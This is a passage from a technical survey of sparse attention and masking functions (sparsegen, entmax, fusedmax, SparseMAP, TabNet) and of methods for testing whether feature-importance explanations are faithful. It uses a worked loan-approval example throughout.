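A positive $\lambda$ rewards concentrated weights and so gives more zeros, while a negative one spreads the weight out. (Laha and colleagues also allow a transformation of each score first, which this version omits.) Expanding the first term and dividing everything by $1 - \lambda$ leaves, apart from a constant, the squared distance between $p$ and $z/(1 - \lambda)$. Therefore

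$$\mathrm{sparsegen}(z; \lambda) = \mathrm{sparsemax}\!\left(\frac{z}{1 - \lambda}\right)$$

The new parameter is thus another form of the multiplier from the previous section, and $1 - \lambda$ acts as a temperature. A feature enters the support if its shortfall, the sum of the gaps between its score and every higher one, is less than $1 - \lambda$ rather than 1. The applicant's shortfalls are 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 3.9, so her mask has one feature at $\lambda = 0.75$, two at 0.5, three at −1 and all four at −3.

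The equivalence also means that a selector free to scale its own scores can cancel $\lambda$ completely by learning scores $1 - \lambda$ times as large, so setting $\lambda$ does not guarantee a particular level of sparsity. This did not happen in Laha and colleagues' translation and summarisation models, where a larger $\lambda$ gave sparser attention on average over the test set. They described the sparser attention maps as more interpretable because they considered it better to have fewer active source words per output word. By that standard, raising $\lambda$ improves interpretability almost by definition, regardless of how it affects the match between the map and the model's reasoning. Meister and colleagues later varied sparsity with the same parameter to test for that match.

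There was little reason to prefer one setting for its accuracy. Laha and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by validation accuracy. From French to English, sparsegen then scored 37.27 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 36.73 for sparsemax and 36.38 for softmax. From English to French, sparsegen and sparsemax both scored 35.78, and softmax scored 36.00.

The same paper questions whether a function should ignore a constant added to every score, as softmax and sparsemax do. Sparsemax gives (0, 1) for scores of 0 and 1 and also for scores of 100 and 101. Laha and colleagues think the second pair should get nearly equal weights, because the scores are nearly equal in proportion. Their sparsehourglass function multiplies the scores by

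$$\frac{1 + Kq}{\left|\sum_i z_i\right| + Kq}$$

before applying sparsemax, where the user chooses $q$. With $q = 1$, the first pair still gives (0, 1) and the second gives about (0.49, 0.51). Which behaviour is preferable depends on whether a score of zero means anything, and for a selector trained with sparsemax it doesn't.

*r-softmax* (Bałazy, Struski and colleagues, 2023) modifies softmax so that the user can control the sparsity rate directly. Other models fix the number of selected inputs or give each input an independent gate.

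### Adapting to the length of the input

A setting that suits short inputs may not suit long ones. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) studies this in transformers, the architecture of most current language models. Each transformer layer runs several attention functions, called heads, in parallel. The paper starts from an advantage of entmax, which is that adding a word to the input leaves the other words' weights unchanged if the new word's score is below the threshold, whereas under softmax it always lowers them. In the loan model, a fifth feature with a score of −1 would cut income's softmax weight from 0.43 to 0.41 but leave the 1.5-entmax mask unchanged.

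Their concern is that a fixed $\alpha$ and a fixed scale could ignore too much of a long input. If scores behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the expected distance between the highest and lowest grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ words. They therefore multiply the scores by a factor that depends on length:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}\Bigl(\bigl(a + b\,(\log n)^{c}\bigr)\, z\Bigr)$$

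Each head learns to compute $b$ and $c$ from the attending word, while the experiments fixed $a$ at 1. A negative $c$ makes the factor shrink as the input gets longer. With $a = 0$ and $c = -0.5$, the factor would exactly offset the growth in the range.

The support depends on the range of the scores and also on how close together the top scores are, and they are closer together in a larger Gaussian sample. A fixed setting could therefore keep more words as the text gets longer, even if they make up a smaller share of it. Vasylenko and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed setting might become either too sparse or too diffuse. Because $c$ can be positive or negative, the model can correct for either problem, and the heads learned quite different scalings.

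The correction made a large difference in a recall task, where small transformers had to find the values paired with given keys. The models trained on sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Vasylenko and colleagues then tested them on much longer ones:

| Attention | Accuracy at 16,384 tokens (%) | Accuracy at 65,536 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| 1.5-entmax, fixed scale | 66.8 | 9.3 |
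| 1.5-entmax, learned scale | 99.0 | 95.3 |

At 16,384 tokens, a projection with exact zeros and a fixed scale gave lower accuracy than one with no zeros. The experiment did not test whether the words in the support explained the answers. The learned scale also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the same scores can produce a different number of zeros in a longer document.

### Masks with structure

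All of these functions treat the features as an unordered list. Niculae and Blondel designed fusedmax for text, where neighbouring words often belong together. Its regulariser adds a charge for every difference in weight between neighbours:

$$\Omega(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p \rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_{i} \lvert p_{i+1} - p_i \rvert$$

The computation first pulls neighbouring scores together, merging some of them into runs with a single value. It then applies sparsemax, which either gives every word in a run the same positive weight or sets the whole run to zero. The method therefore assumes that a good explanation consists of contiguous phrases whose words are equally important.

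The assumption does harm here because the bank's features have no natural order. With $\kappa = 0.3$, three times the default, and the columns in their usual order, income and age merge and get 0.5 each. If someone moves the postcode column between income and age, the same scores give income 0.63, age 0.18 and debt 0.18. Age is no longer next to income and merges with debt instead, so debt becomes a stated reason only because a column moved. A related function, oscarmax, doesn't depend on the order of the features, but it still encourages equal weights within groups of them.

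Fusedmax scored slightly higher than softmax and sparsemax on most measures of summary quality, and its 82.41% accuracy on the SNLI sentence pairs was level with sparsemax. The evidence that its phrases explain decisions again rests on how they look. For a premise about a band performing at a concert while the audience dances, and the hypothesis "No one is dancing", Niculae and Blondel credit fusedmax with finding the meaningful segment "band is playing". The phrase is readable, but the part of the premise that contradicts the hypothesis is the dancing audience.

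*SparseMAP* (Niculae et al., 2018) extends the idea from single features to whole structures, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence or a one-to-one matching between the words of two sentences. The score of a structure is the sum of the scores of its parts. SparseMAP returns a weighted combination of a few structures, regularised by the squared norm of the weights it gives the parts. There are too many structures to list, since two sentences of 20 words have more than $10^{18}$ matchings. The algorithm instead searches repeatedly for the best structure, each time lowering the scores of parts that already have weight, and adjusts the combination until no new structure improves it.

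A zero in such a combination can mean something quite different from a low score. Suppose a network matches the words of "dogs frolicking" with those of "dogs swimming", using these scores:

| | dogs | swimming |
|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 2.6 | 0 |
| **frolicking** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Sparsemax on the second row alone gives "frolicking" a weight of 0.75 on "dogs" and 0.25 on "swimming". SparseMAP instead distributes weight over complete matchings, and there are two here. The one that pairs "dogs" with "dogs" and "frolicking" with "swimming" scores 2.9, and the other scores 0.8. The gap is large enough for the first matching to take all the weight, so "frolicking" has a weight of 1 on "swimming" and zero on "dogs". "Frolicking" scores higher with "dogs" than with "swimming", but that pair gets zero weight because "dogs" already has a partner. Using SparseMAP for explanation assumes that a good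 explanation is a short list of complete, consistent alternatives. That is reasonable for grammar, where an ambiguous sentence may have two or three sensible trees, but harder to justify for reasons, because several reasons can point to the same fact.

### What the length of a mask can tell a reader

Before training the loan model, the bank has to choose a regulariser and its settings. For the applicant's scores, that choice alone determines whether she sees one, two, three or four reasons. During training the scores adapt to the chosen function, but the choice still has a large effect on trained models. In Peters and colleagues' 2019 German-to-English translation systems, softmax gave weight to all the source words, 24.25 on average, while 1.5-entmax gave weight to an average of 5.55 and sparsemax to 3.75. When they varied only the attention's $\alpha$, sparser attention improved accuracy,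 but only very slightly.

The matchings in SparseMAP are a more extreme case. Niculae and colleagues used them in place of softmax alignments in a network that judges whether one sentence entails another. On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, the original network gave weight to every pair of words and was 76.05% accurate. With matchings, 8% of the word pairs had weight and accuracy was 76.13%. On SNLI, 15% of the word pairs had weight, and accuracy fell from 86.52% to 86.05%. Scores also differ little in more recent transformers. On six short-text benchmarks, Vasylenko and colleagues' 420-million-parameter language models scored within 1.5 points of each other with softmax and with fixed-scale entmax, though on three of the six both were close to guessing.

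The result shows that the entailment task can be done with non-zero weights on only 8% of word pairs. It doesn't show how many pairs the original softmax network relied on, because the sparse network was trained from the start to work with few pairs, and its encoder could learn to put more of each sentence into the vectors that receive weight. It also doesn't show how many words influenced either network.

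A mask can also include features that the predictor doesn't use. The applicant's 1.5-entmax mask gives debt a weight of 0.09, but the predictor in the previous section adds the income weight to five times the age weight and has no term for debt. Debt would appear on her list of reasons even though it adds nothing to her risk figure.

Comparisons within a single model are more reliable. If the same function and settings produce a mask with one feature for one applicant and three for another, the selector's scores were further apart for the first applicant. This difference describes only the selector, and finding out how many features the decision depended on requires changing the features and running the model again.

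## How faithfulness is tested

Most faithfulness tests delete part of an input, usually by replacing it with an uninformative value, and measure how the output changes. In a model with a built-in mask, a deletion changes the value the predictor receives and may also change the mask, because the selector reads the same input. Testers therefore have to choose whether to hold the mask fixed or let the model recompute it, and this choice can reverse the result.

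### Holding the mask fixed or recomputing it

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions from mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here that variable is the mask. Let $M(a)$ be the mask that the selector computes from input $a$, and let $Y(a, m)$ be the output for input $a$ and mask $m$. For a single example, changing the input from $a$ to $a^*$ has these effects:

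$$\text{total} = Y(a^*, M(a^*)) - Y(a, M(a)) \qquad \text{direct} = Y(a^*, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

In the first loan model, postcode had no direct effect but a large total effect. For a feature in the support, the direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the predictor is unchanged, so risk is still the masked income gap plus five times the masked age gap. The applicant is again one unit below the benchmark on both. The selector now computes income's score as 1.2 times the income gap, while age's score stays at 0.8 and postcode's at −0.5. Her mask is still (0.7, 0.3, 0). Deleting income sets its gap, and therefore its score, to 0, and sparsemax then returns (0.1, 0.9, 0).

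| Income | Mask (income, age, postcode) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| As filed | Original: 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 2.2 |
| Deleted | Original: 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1.5 |
| Deleted | Recomputed: 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 4.5 |
| As filed | Recomputed: 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 4.6 |

Deleting income lowers the applicant's risk by 0.7 if the mask stays fixed, but raises it by 2.3 if the mask is recomputed. The weights must sum to one, so the recomputed mask shifts income's weight to age, which the predictor multiplies by five. The first result suggests that her low income counted against her, and the second suggests that it kept her risk down. Only the second predicts what would happen if she reapplied with a higher income, because the bank's model would compute a new mask.

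The indirect effect is the effect that passes through the mask. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied these ideas to attention in language models, reports that direct and indirect effects approximately add up to the total effect. In the loan model they add up only roughly. Changing only the mask raises the risk by 2.4, and adding the direct effect of −0.7 gives 1.7, while the total effect is 2.3. The figures differ because the network multiplies the mask by the features, so changes to the two interact.

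Holding the mask fixed also makes the sufficiency test impossible to fail when the predictor receives only the masked raw features. Deleting everything outside the mask's support then leaves the output unchanged, so any mask looks sufficient, however the selector chose it.

### Rank correlation with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, calculated importance scores for the words of a text by other methods and checked whether attention weights put the words in the same order. One of these methods, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and reruns the model. Meister and colleagues write the score of word $i$ as

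$$D_i = \frac{\lvert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-i} \rvert}{\sum_k \lvert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k} \rvert}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original prediction and $\hat{y}_{-i}$ is the prediction without the word. The absolute value discards the direction of the change. In the example above, the rise of 2.3 would therefore count as evidence of income's importance, without any sign that low income had helped the applicant.

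The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$. It is the number of feature pairs that both methods rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

In the first loan model, where only the postcode set the mask, income has the largest weight, followed by age and then postcode. Replacing each feature with the benchmark customer's value changes the risk by 0.7 for income, 1.5 for age and 0 for postcode. The rankings by weight and by effect agree on two of the three pairs, so $\tau$ is 1/3. If the tester keeps the same model and mask but replaces the postcode with a northern one instead, the postcode's effect becomes 1.2, the rankings agree on only one pair, and $\tau$ is −1/3.

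Jain and Wallace's other main method ranked words by the gradient of the output. They held the attention weights fixed to measure how the output responds to a word when the weights are those shown in the heatmap. Their leave-one-out scores let the attention change, so those scores also include a word's influence through the attention weights. They still found that the two methods gave comparable results. Even with fixed attention, a word with zero weight can affect the output through the vectors of other words.

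Long texts can also add noise to the correlations. The film reviews in one of Jain and Wallace's datasets average about 180 words. If only ten words in such a review matter, 89% of all word pairs consist of two words that don't, and their order may be arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this noise could lower their correlations, but argue that it should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out scores.

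With sparse masks, most of those pairs are ties. Meister and colleagues use $\tau_b$, a version of Kendall's measure that adjusts for ties but can still give a good mask a low score. Suppose a mask gives weight to exactly the ten words that matter, in the right order, and the other 170 words have tiny but distinct leave-one-out scores. The highest $\tau_b$ this mask can get is about 0.33. A softmax mask that ranked the same ten words correctly at the top and the rest at random would average about 0.11, but one that also ranked the rest correctly would reach 1. Switching between dense and sparse masks can therefore raise or lower the correlation even when both identify the same important words.

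A low correlation also doesn't show which of the two rankings is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and Meister and colleagues give the same caution about their own results.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that test a rationale as a whole. *ERASER* is a collection of seven language datasets in which people marked the text that supports each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

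$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency loss} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues call the second measure simply "sufficiency", but a lower value is better.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 when the tester deletes the rationale and is 0.85 when the model receives only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the prediction depends heavily on those words. The sufficiency loss is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction.

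Now suppose the review praises the film in several places, and a shorter rationale contains only one of the praising phrases. The probability is 0.90 with that phrase alone and 0.80 without it, because the other praise remains. The shorter rationale has a sufficiency loss of zero, which is better than the first rationale's, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.10. Shanklin and colleagues argue that more precise measurement cannot settle such conflicts. The tester has to decide what the explanation is meant to show in the setting where people will use it.

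Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find a third group, which tests whether importance scores predict the size of each change in the model's output. One of these criteria, infidelity, averages the squared difference between the predicted and observed changes. If we read the weights in the first loan mask as predicted changes, the 0.7 on income would match the observed change exactly, but the 0.3 on age would be far below the observed change of 1.5.

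Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident without the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues describe this as counter-intuitive if the rationale was really the reason for the prediction. A mask can also cause it by reassigning weight. When income was deleted in the earlier example, its weight moved to age and raised the risk, even though income had contributed to the original figure.

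DeYoung and colleagues test weights, rather than a fixed rationale, by deleting or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results. This suits softmax better than sparsemax. If a sparse mask gives weight to ten words out of 180, the top 50% includes 80 words with zero weight, and which 80 depends on how the software orders ties. Testing the support itself makes more sense for a sparse mask.

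The scores also need to be compared with those of a random ranking. On *ERASER*'s sentence-pair dataset, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, slightly better than the random ranking's 0.081, but its sufficiency loss of 0.583 was worse than the random ranking's 0.487. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses both measures, applying them to large language models.

### Why deleted inputs are unlike the training data

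The model has not been trained on reviews with half their words missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates why this is a problem with a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. The tester replaces the word with a "mask" token, a placeholder for missing text. This token did not appear in the model's training on the task, so the model's prediction depends largely on its starting parameters and training settings. Every comprehensiveness score subtracts a prediction on this kind of altered input from the model's prediction on the full text.

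Hase and colleagues are concerned that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, while deletion tests measure its response to unfamiliar inputs, which also reflects accidents such as the random seed. A more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues think the cause is clear for a particular trained model, since the tester replaced the features and the prediction changed.

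They compared five ways of deleting words: blocking attention to them, inserting the placeholder, removing them from the sequence, replacing their vectors with zeros, and averaging over words that another model suggests. Blocking attention and inserting the placeholder disturbed the models least. In one setting, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the placeholder did, although the deleted words were the same.

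Their remedy was to add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with deletions. The differences between the deletion methods almost disappeared. The comprehensiveness of the best explanations from a random search fell by as much as 24.16 points, so a large part of some high scores had come from how the models processed unfamiliar inputs. The remedy only helps a bank that deploys the retrained model, because the original model may behave differently.

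That random search tried random sets of words within a limited computing budget and kept the one with the best score. In 9 of 10 comparisons, its sufficiency scores were better than those of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. If a search that uses no knowledge of language can find sufficient sets so easily, sufficiency alone is weak evidence that a particular set was the basis for the prediction.

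Work since then has found the same sensitivity in image models. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods under deletion tests depends heavily on the replacement value. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that a constant replacement value can make an important region look unimportant if the region already matches that value. Similarly, if an applicant's age equals the benchmark, setting it to the benchmark changes nothing, even if being younger or older would have changed the decision.

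In a model with a sparse mask, the predictor is trained on inputs with many zeros, so one more may not be very unusual for it. Recomputing the mask after a deletion gives the correct total effect for that replacement value. But because the selector normally receives complete inputs, the new mask may be one that it would never produce for a real applicant.

### Deletion followed by retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the problem by training a new model on the altered data. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

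1. Rank the features of every training and test example by the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an uninformative value, such as an image's average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, repeating this five times because runs vary.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data. A larger fall means a better ranking.

When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large photo collection, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held much of the information needed to classify the images. Most of the original drop came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on. When tested with retraining, three common gradient-based explanation methods did no better than random rankings.

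But *GANMEX* (2020) points out that, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures how well a method finds key features of the dataset more than how well the method explains one particular model. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model may learn to infer income from postcode and stay accurate, even if the original model relied entirely on income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They also note that the retrained model could start using features the original ignored, so if a model selects its features, they advise removing the ignored ones first. This advice is hard to apply when the mask varies between applicants, because the selector may read a feature even where the mask gives it zero weight.

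The score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photograph at random. Retrained accuracy was 71.0% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither deletion used any information about the model, but the rectangle would score far better under ROAR. Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of several methods, which cannot add information about the model. One type of blurring improved the mean score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Hooker and colleagues had found that the two best families of methods in their test tended to remove whole objects, so some of their success may have come from the shape of the deleted regions.

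ROAR can even give its best score to an explanation that leaves out a deciding feature. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove this in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, using three independent coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explanation selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never selects $c$. Once ROAR removes the selected flip, the other two don't help predict the label, so a retrained model can only guess. This is the best possible ROAR result, so adding $c$ to the explanation could not improve it. $c$ is a control-flow feature, which determines which other features matter, much as postcode does in the loan model.

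Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a retrained model can learn to predict the answer from which features were deleted, so its accuracy may stay high after the informative features are gone. Their EVAL-X test and Puli and colleagues' STRIPE-X are meant to detect explanations that reveal the answer this way.

### Data with known relevant features

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating synthetic data, because they then know which features determine the label. Jethani and colleagues describe a dataset in which the feature $x_{11}$ determines which group of the other features produces the label. Researchers who compare a mask with the known correct features can see if it omits $x_{11}$, even though ROAR could give that mask a good score.

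The key describes the data, however, and a trained model may use different features. Hooker and colleagues' own artificial dataset is a good example. It has 16 features, generated by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so Hooker and colleagues count four features as informative. They then deleted the other 12 first, which is the worst possible ranking by that key. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held until the deletions reached the four informative features. They concluded that retraining had corrected a false result.

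The formula suggests another interpretation. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, so a model can use the 12 "uninformative" ones to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. Given enough data, the least-squares model that they used has weights proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

which are generally non-zero for all 16 features. Deleting the 12 therefore harms the original model partly because it really uses them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the remaining four, so its accuracy holds. The test without retraining was closer to the truth about the original model, and ROAR was closer to the truth about the data. A faithful explanation of the original model would have lost points for including features outside the key.

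When features are correlated, the features a model uses often differ from those in the answer key. If two features are nearly identical and only one generates the label, a model can use either one and be equally accurate. A mask that selects the feature in the key would get a perfect score even if the model used the other.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examines explanations across sets of models that perform about equally well. It measures how closely SHAP's ranking of features, which is based on Shapley values, matches each model's sensitivity to them. The rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.66 on California house prices but only 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality, where the data contain eleven correlated chemical measurements. Random rankings scored about zero, well below both. The paper attributes the lower figures on wine quality to the correlated features, which is plausible,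 but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### Testing the tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a test is uninformative if a method passes it by definition. For example, some tests check whether importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Shapley values always do, so they pass whether or not they divide the difference usefully. The sufficiency test with a fixed mask has the same weakness.

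*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) evaluates tests by their diagnosticity, which is how often a test rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one for the same prediction. Random choice would be right half the time. The paper extends this idea to explanations written in ordinary language, using models that researchers have edited to change what they rely on. These edits help produce pairs in which one explanation is more faithful than the other. With a bank's model, nobody knows in advance which explanation is more faithful, and a test that works well on edited language models may do worse on a selector whose weights change whenever the tester deletes a feature.

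## What a zero in a TabNet mask does and does not guarantee

TabNet is the best-known network that uses sparsemax to mask input features, and the guide to its R version on CRAN describes the masks as an "intrinsic explainability feature". Arık and Pfister claim that a feature with zero weight contributes nothing, but this was false in the loan model because the selector read the postcode. TabNet's selector can also read features that get zero weight, because it reads every feature once before it applies the first mask.

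### One decision step

TabNet passes the same features to several steps in turn, three by default in the R version. Each step works as follows:

1. A small layer $h_i$ turns $a[i-1]$, a list of numbers from the previous step, into one score per feature.
2. TabNet multiplies each score by a prior $P[i-1]$, which depends on how much earlier steps used that feature.
3. Sparsemax turns the results into the mask $M[i]$.
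4. TabNet multiplies the features $x$ by the mask and passes them to a block $f_i$, the feature transformer.
5. TabNet splits the block's output into $d[i]$, which goes towards the decision, and $a[i]$, which the next step uses to compute its mask.

In symbols, for a single applicant,

$$M[i] = \mathrm{sparsemax}\bigl(P[i-1] \cdot h_i(a[i-1])\bigr) \qquad \bigl[d[i],\, a[i]\bigr] = f_i\bigl(M[i] \cdot x\bigr)$$

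where the dots multiply entry by entry. Despite its name, the feature transformer contains no attention. In Arık and Pfister's example it has four layers, two common to all steps and two specific to each. Every layer computes two sets of numbers and uses one set, squashed to between 0 and 1, to scale the other. After the last step, TabNet sets any negative entries of each $d[i]$ to zero (an operation called ReLU), adds the results across steps and applies a final linear layer to get the output.

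The prior starts at one for every feature, and each step multiplies it by $\gamma$ minus the feature's weight:

$$P[i] = \prod_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(\gamma - M[j]\bigr)$$

With $\gamma$ at 1.3, the R version's default, a first mask of (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) for the loan applicant gives priors of 0.65 for income, 0.95 for age, and 1.3 for both debt and postcode. Suppose the second step's layer produces the same scores as the first, 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the priors gives about 0.78, 0.86, 0.39 and −0.65, and the second mask is (0.44, 0.51, 0.05, 0). Debt gets no weight in the first step but some in the second, so a zero in one step's mask doesn't mean that TabNet ignores the feature.

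Arık and Pfister write that $\gamma = 1$ forces TabNet to use each feature in only one step. A user of a public implementation, sciengineer (2023), pointed out in *The mask tensor M in script needs to be transformed* that a feature would need a weight of 1 for this to happen, which is rare when many features share the total. Even a weight of 1 isn't enough, because it reduces the feature's prior to zero, which only sets its next score to zero, and other features can score lower. If income had all the weight in the first step and the other three features scored −0.5 in the second, income would still get a weight of 0.625 in the second mask.

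Arık and Pfister also add a penalty to the training loss to make the masks sparser. It is the average entropy of the masks over the steps and over the $B$ examples in a training batch:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{steps}}\,B} \sum_{i} \sum_{b} \sum_{j} M_{b,j}[i]\, \log\bigl(M_{b,j}[i] + \epsilon\bigr)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A mask with all its weight on one feature has an entropy of 0, the applicant's first mask has 0.65, and equal weights on all four features would give 1.39. The penalty treats each mask separately, so it doesn't discourage different steps from selecting the same feature.

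### What multiplying by zero removes

The claim is correct within a step, as it was for the direct effect in the loan model. If debt has a weight of zero, the feature transformer receives a zero in place of the debt value, whatever the applicant owes.

The meaning of the zero depends on how the software prepares the data. *tab network*, the source code of an R implementation, normalises each input column before masking it by subtracting the column's average, dividing by its spread, and then applying a learned scale and shift. PyTorch Frame's *Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet* does the same. If we ignore the learned shift, zero is the column's average. The step therefore treats the applicant as someone with average debt, an assumption that may be favourable or unfavourable to her.

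A non-zero weight can be misleading for the same reason. An applicant with exactly average income has a normalised income of zero, so the feature transformer receives zero for it whether the weight is 0.9 or 0. A weight of 0.9 would highlight income even though masking it out would change nothing in that step.

The mask also applies to the columns the network receives, which may not match the features a person would name. By default, PyTorch Frame turns a categorical feature such as postcode into two numbers, each with its own mask entry. Arık and Pfister avoid this problem by using a single number for each categorical feature. PyTorch Frame's masks also have no exact zeros, because its developers replaced sparsemax with softmax, which they say in a code comment performs better. The R package, according to *tabnet_nn* (2026), offers a choice of sparsemax or entmax. Two banks that both say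 they use TabNet could therefore give the same applicant different kinds of mask.

### The pass before the first mask

The first mask depends on $a[0]$, which no earlier step produces. Both the R code and PyTorch Frame compute $a[0]$ by running all the features, unmasked, through an extra feature transformer. They keep the part of the output meant for the selector and discard the part meant for the decision, so the unmasked features can affect the prediction only through the masks.

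A small example shows how much influence that allows. Suppose a TabNet has one step and three features, and $x_1$ is either 0 or 1. The extra transformer passes on the value of $x_1$, and the next layer assigns scores of 0 to $x_1$, $2x_1$ to $x_2$ and $2 - 2x_1$ to $x_3$. For simplicity, the step adds up its masked features and the final layer outputs the sum.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Scores | Mask | Output |
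|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 3 |

The weight on $x_1$ is zero in every row, yet changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1. In the first row, $x_3$ also has a weight of zero, but raising $x_3$ from 1 to 5 does not change the output. A reader who sees only the first mask therefore cannot tell which of these two features affects the output.

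Nothing in TabNet's architecture requires a mask to give $x_1$ any weight, although a model could learn to do so. Arık and Pfister report that theirs did for the feature that played this role in one of their synthetic datasets. Within a single step, however, the entropy penalty favours giving $x_1$ zero weight. A mask that split its weight equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have an entropy of 0.69, while the masks in the table have zero entropy.

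The extra pass is also the only way a feature with zero weight at every step can affect the output. Suppose the first mask were the same for every applicant, and two applicants differed only in their postcode, which had zero weight at every step. The first step would give identical results for both, because it multiplies the postcode by zero. The second mask depends only on those results and the prior, so it would also be identical. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so both applicants would get the same prediction.

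In a GitHub discussion, a user objected that every TabNet selector after the first works from masked features, and asked how it could choose well among features it had not received. The user proposed computing each mask from the raw features, while still using the earlier masks as a prior. This might select better features, although the user had not yet run a benchmark. But unselected features could then influence every mask directly, so even a constant first mask would no longer make the zeros reliable.

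### Weights that rescale a feature

A weight between 0 and 1 selects a feature and also shrinks it. GitHub's *Research : Binary Mask vs Sparse Mask?*, another discussion among TabNet users, gives the example of a 50-year-old whose age has a weight of 0.5. The next layer receives an age of 25, the same input it would receive for a 25-year-old with a weight of 1 or a 75-year-old with a weight of one third.

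Because the software normalises the features first, the weight actually pulls values towards the average rather than towards zero years. If the average age is 40 and we again ignore the learned shift, a 50-year-old with a weight of 0.5 enters as 45. A 60-year-old with a weight of 0.25 also enters as 45, so the ambiguity remains.

Later layers can sometimes undo the change. If age had a weight of 0.5 for every applicant, the next layer could double its coefficient for age, and the predictions would be the same as with a weight of 1. The layers in the feature transformer also normalise their results, which cancels any rescaling that is uniform across applicants. A uniform weight of 0.5 therefore gives no information about how much age matters. If the weight varies between applicants, the next layer can correct for it only when the other masked features indicate what the weight was. One participant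 in the discussion thought the network might learn to do this, since the mask comes from the input.

Variable weights can also carry information about features that the mask leaves out. Suppose two applicants, one in the south and one in the north, both have a normalised age of 1. If the selector uses their postcodes to give age a weight of 0.3 for the southern applicant and 0.6 for the northern one, the feature transformer receives masked ages of 0.3 and 0.6. These values contain information about postcode, even though postcode has zero weight in both masks.

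### Adding up the steps

A bank that wants to give an applicant one list of reasons has to combine the masks from all the steps. Arık and Pfister weight each step by the sum of its positive decision outputs,

$$\eta[i] = \sum_{c} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(d_c[i]\bigr)$$

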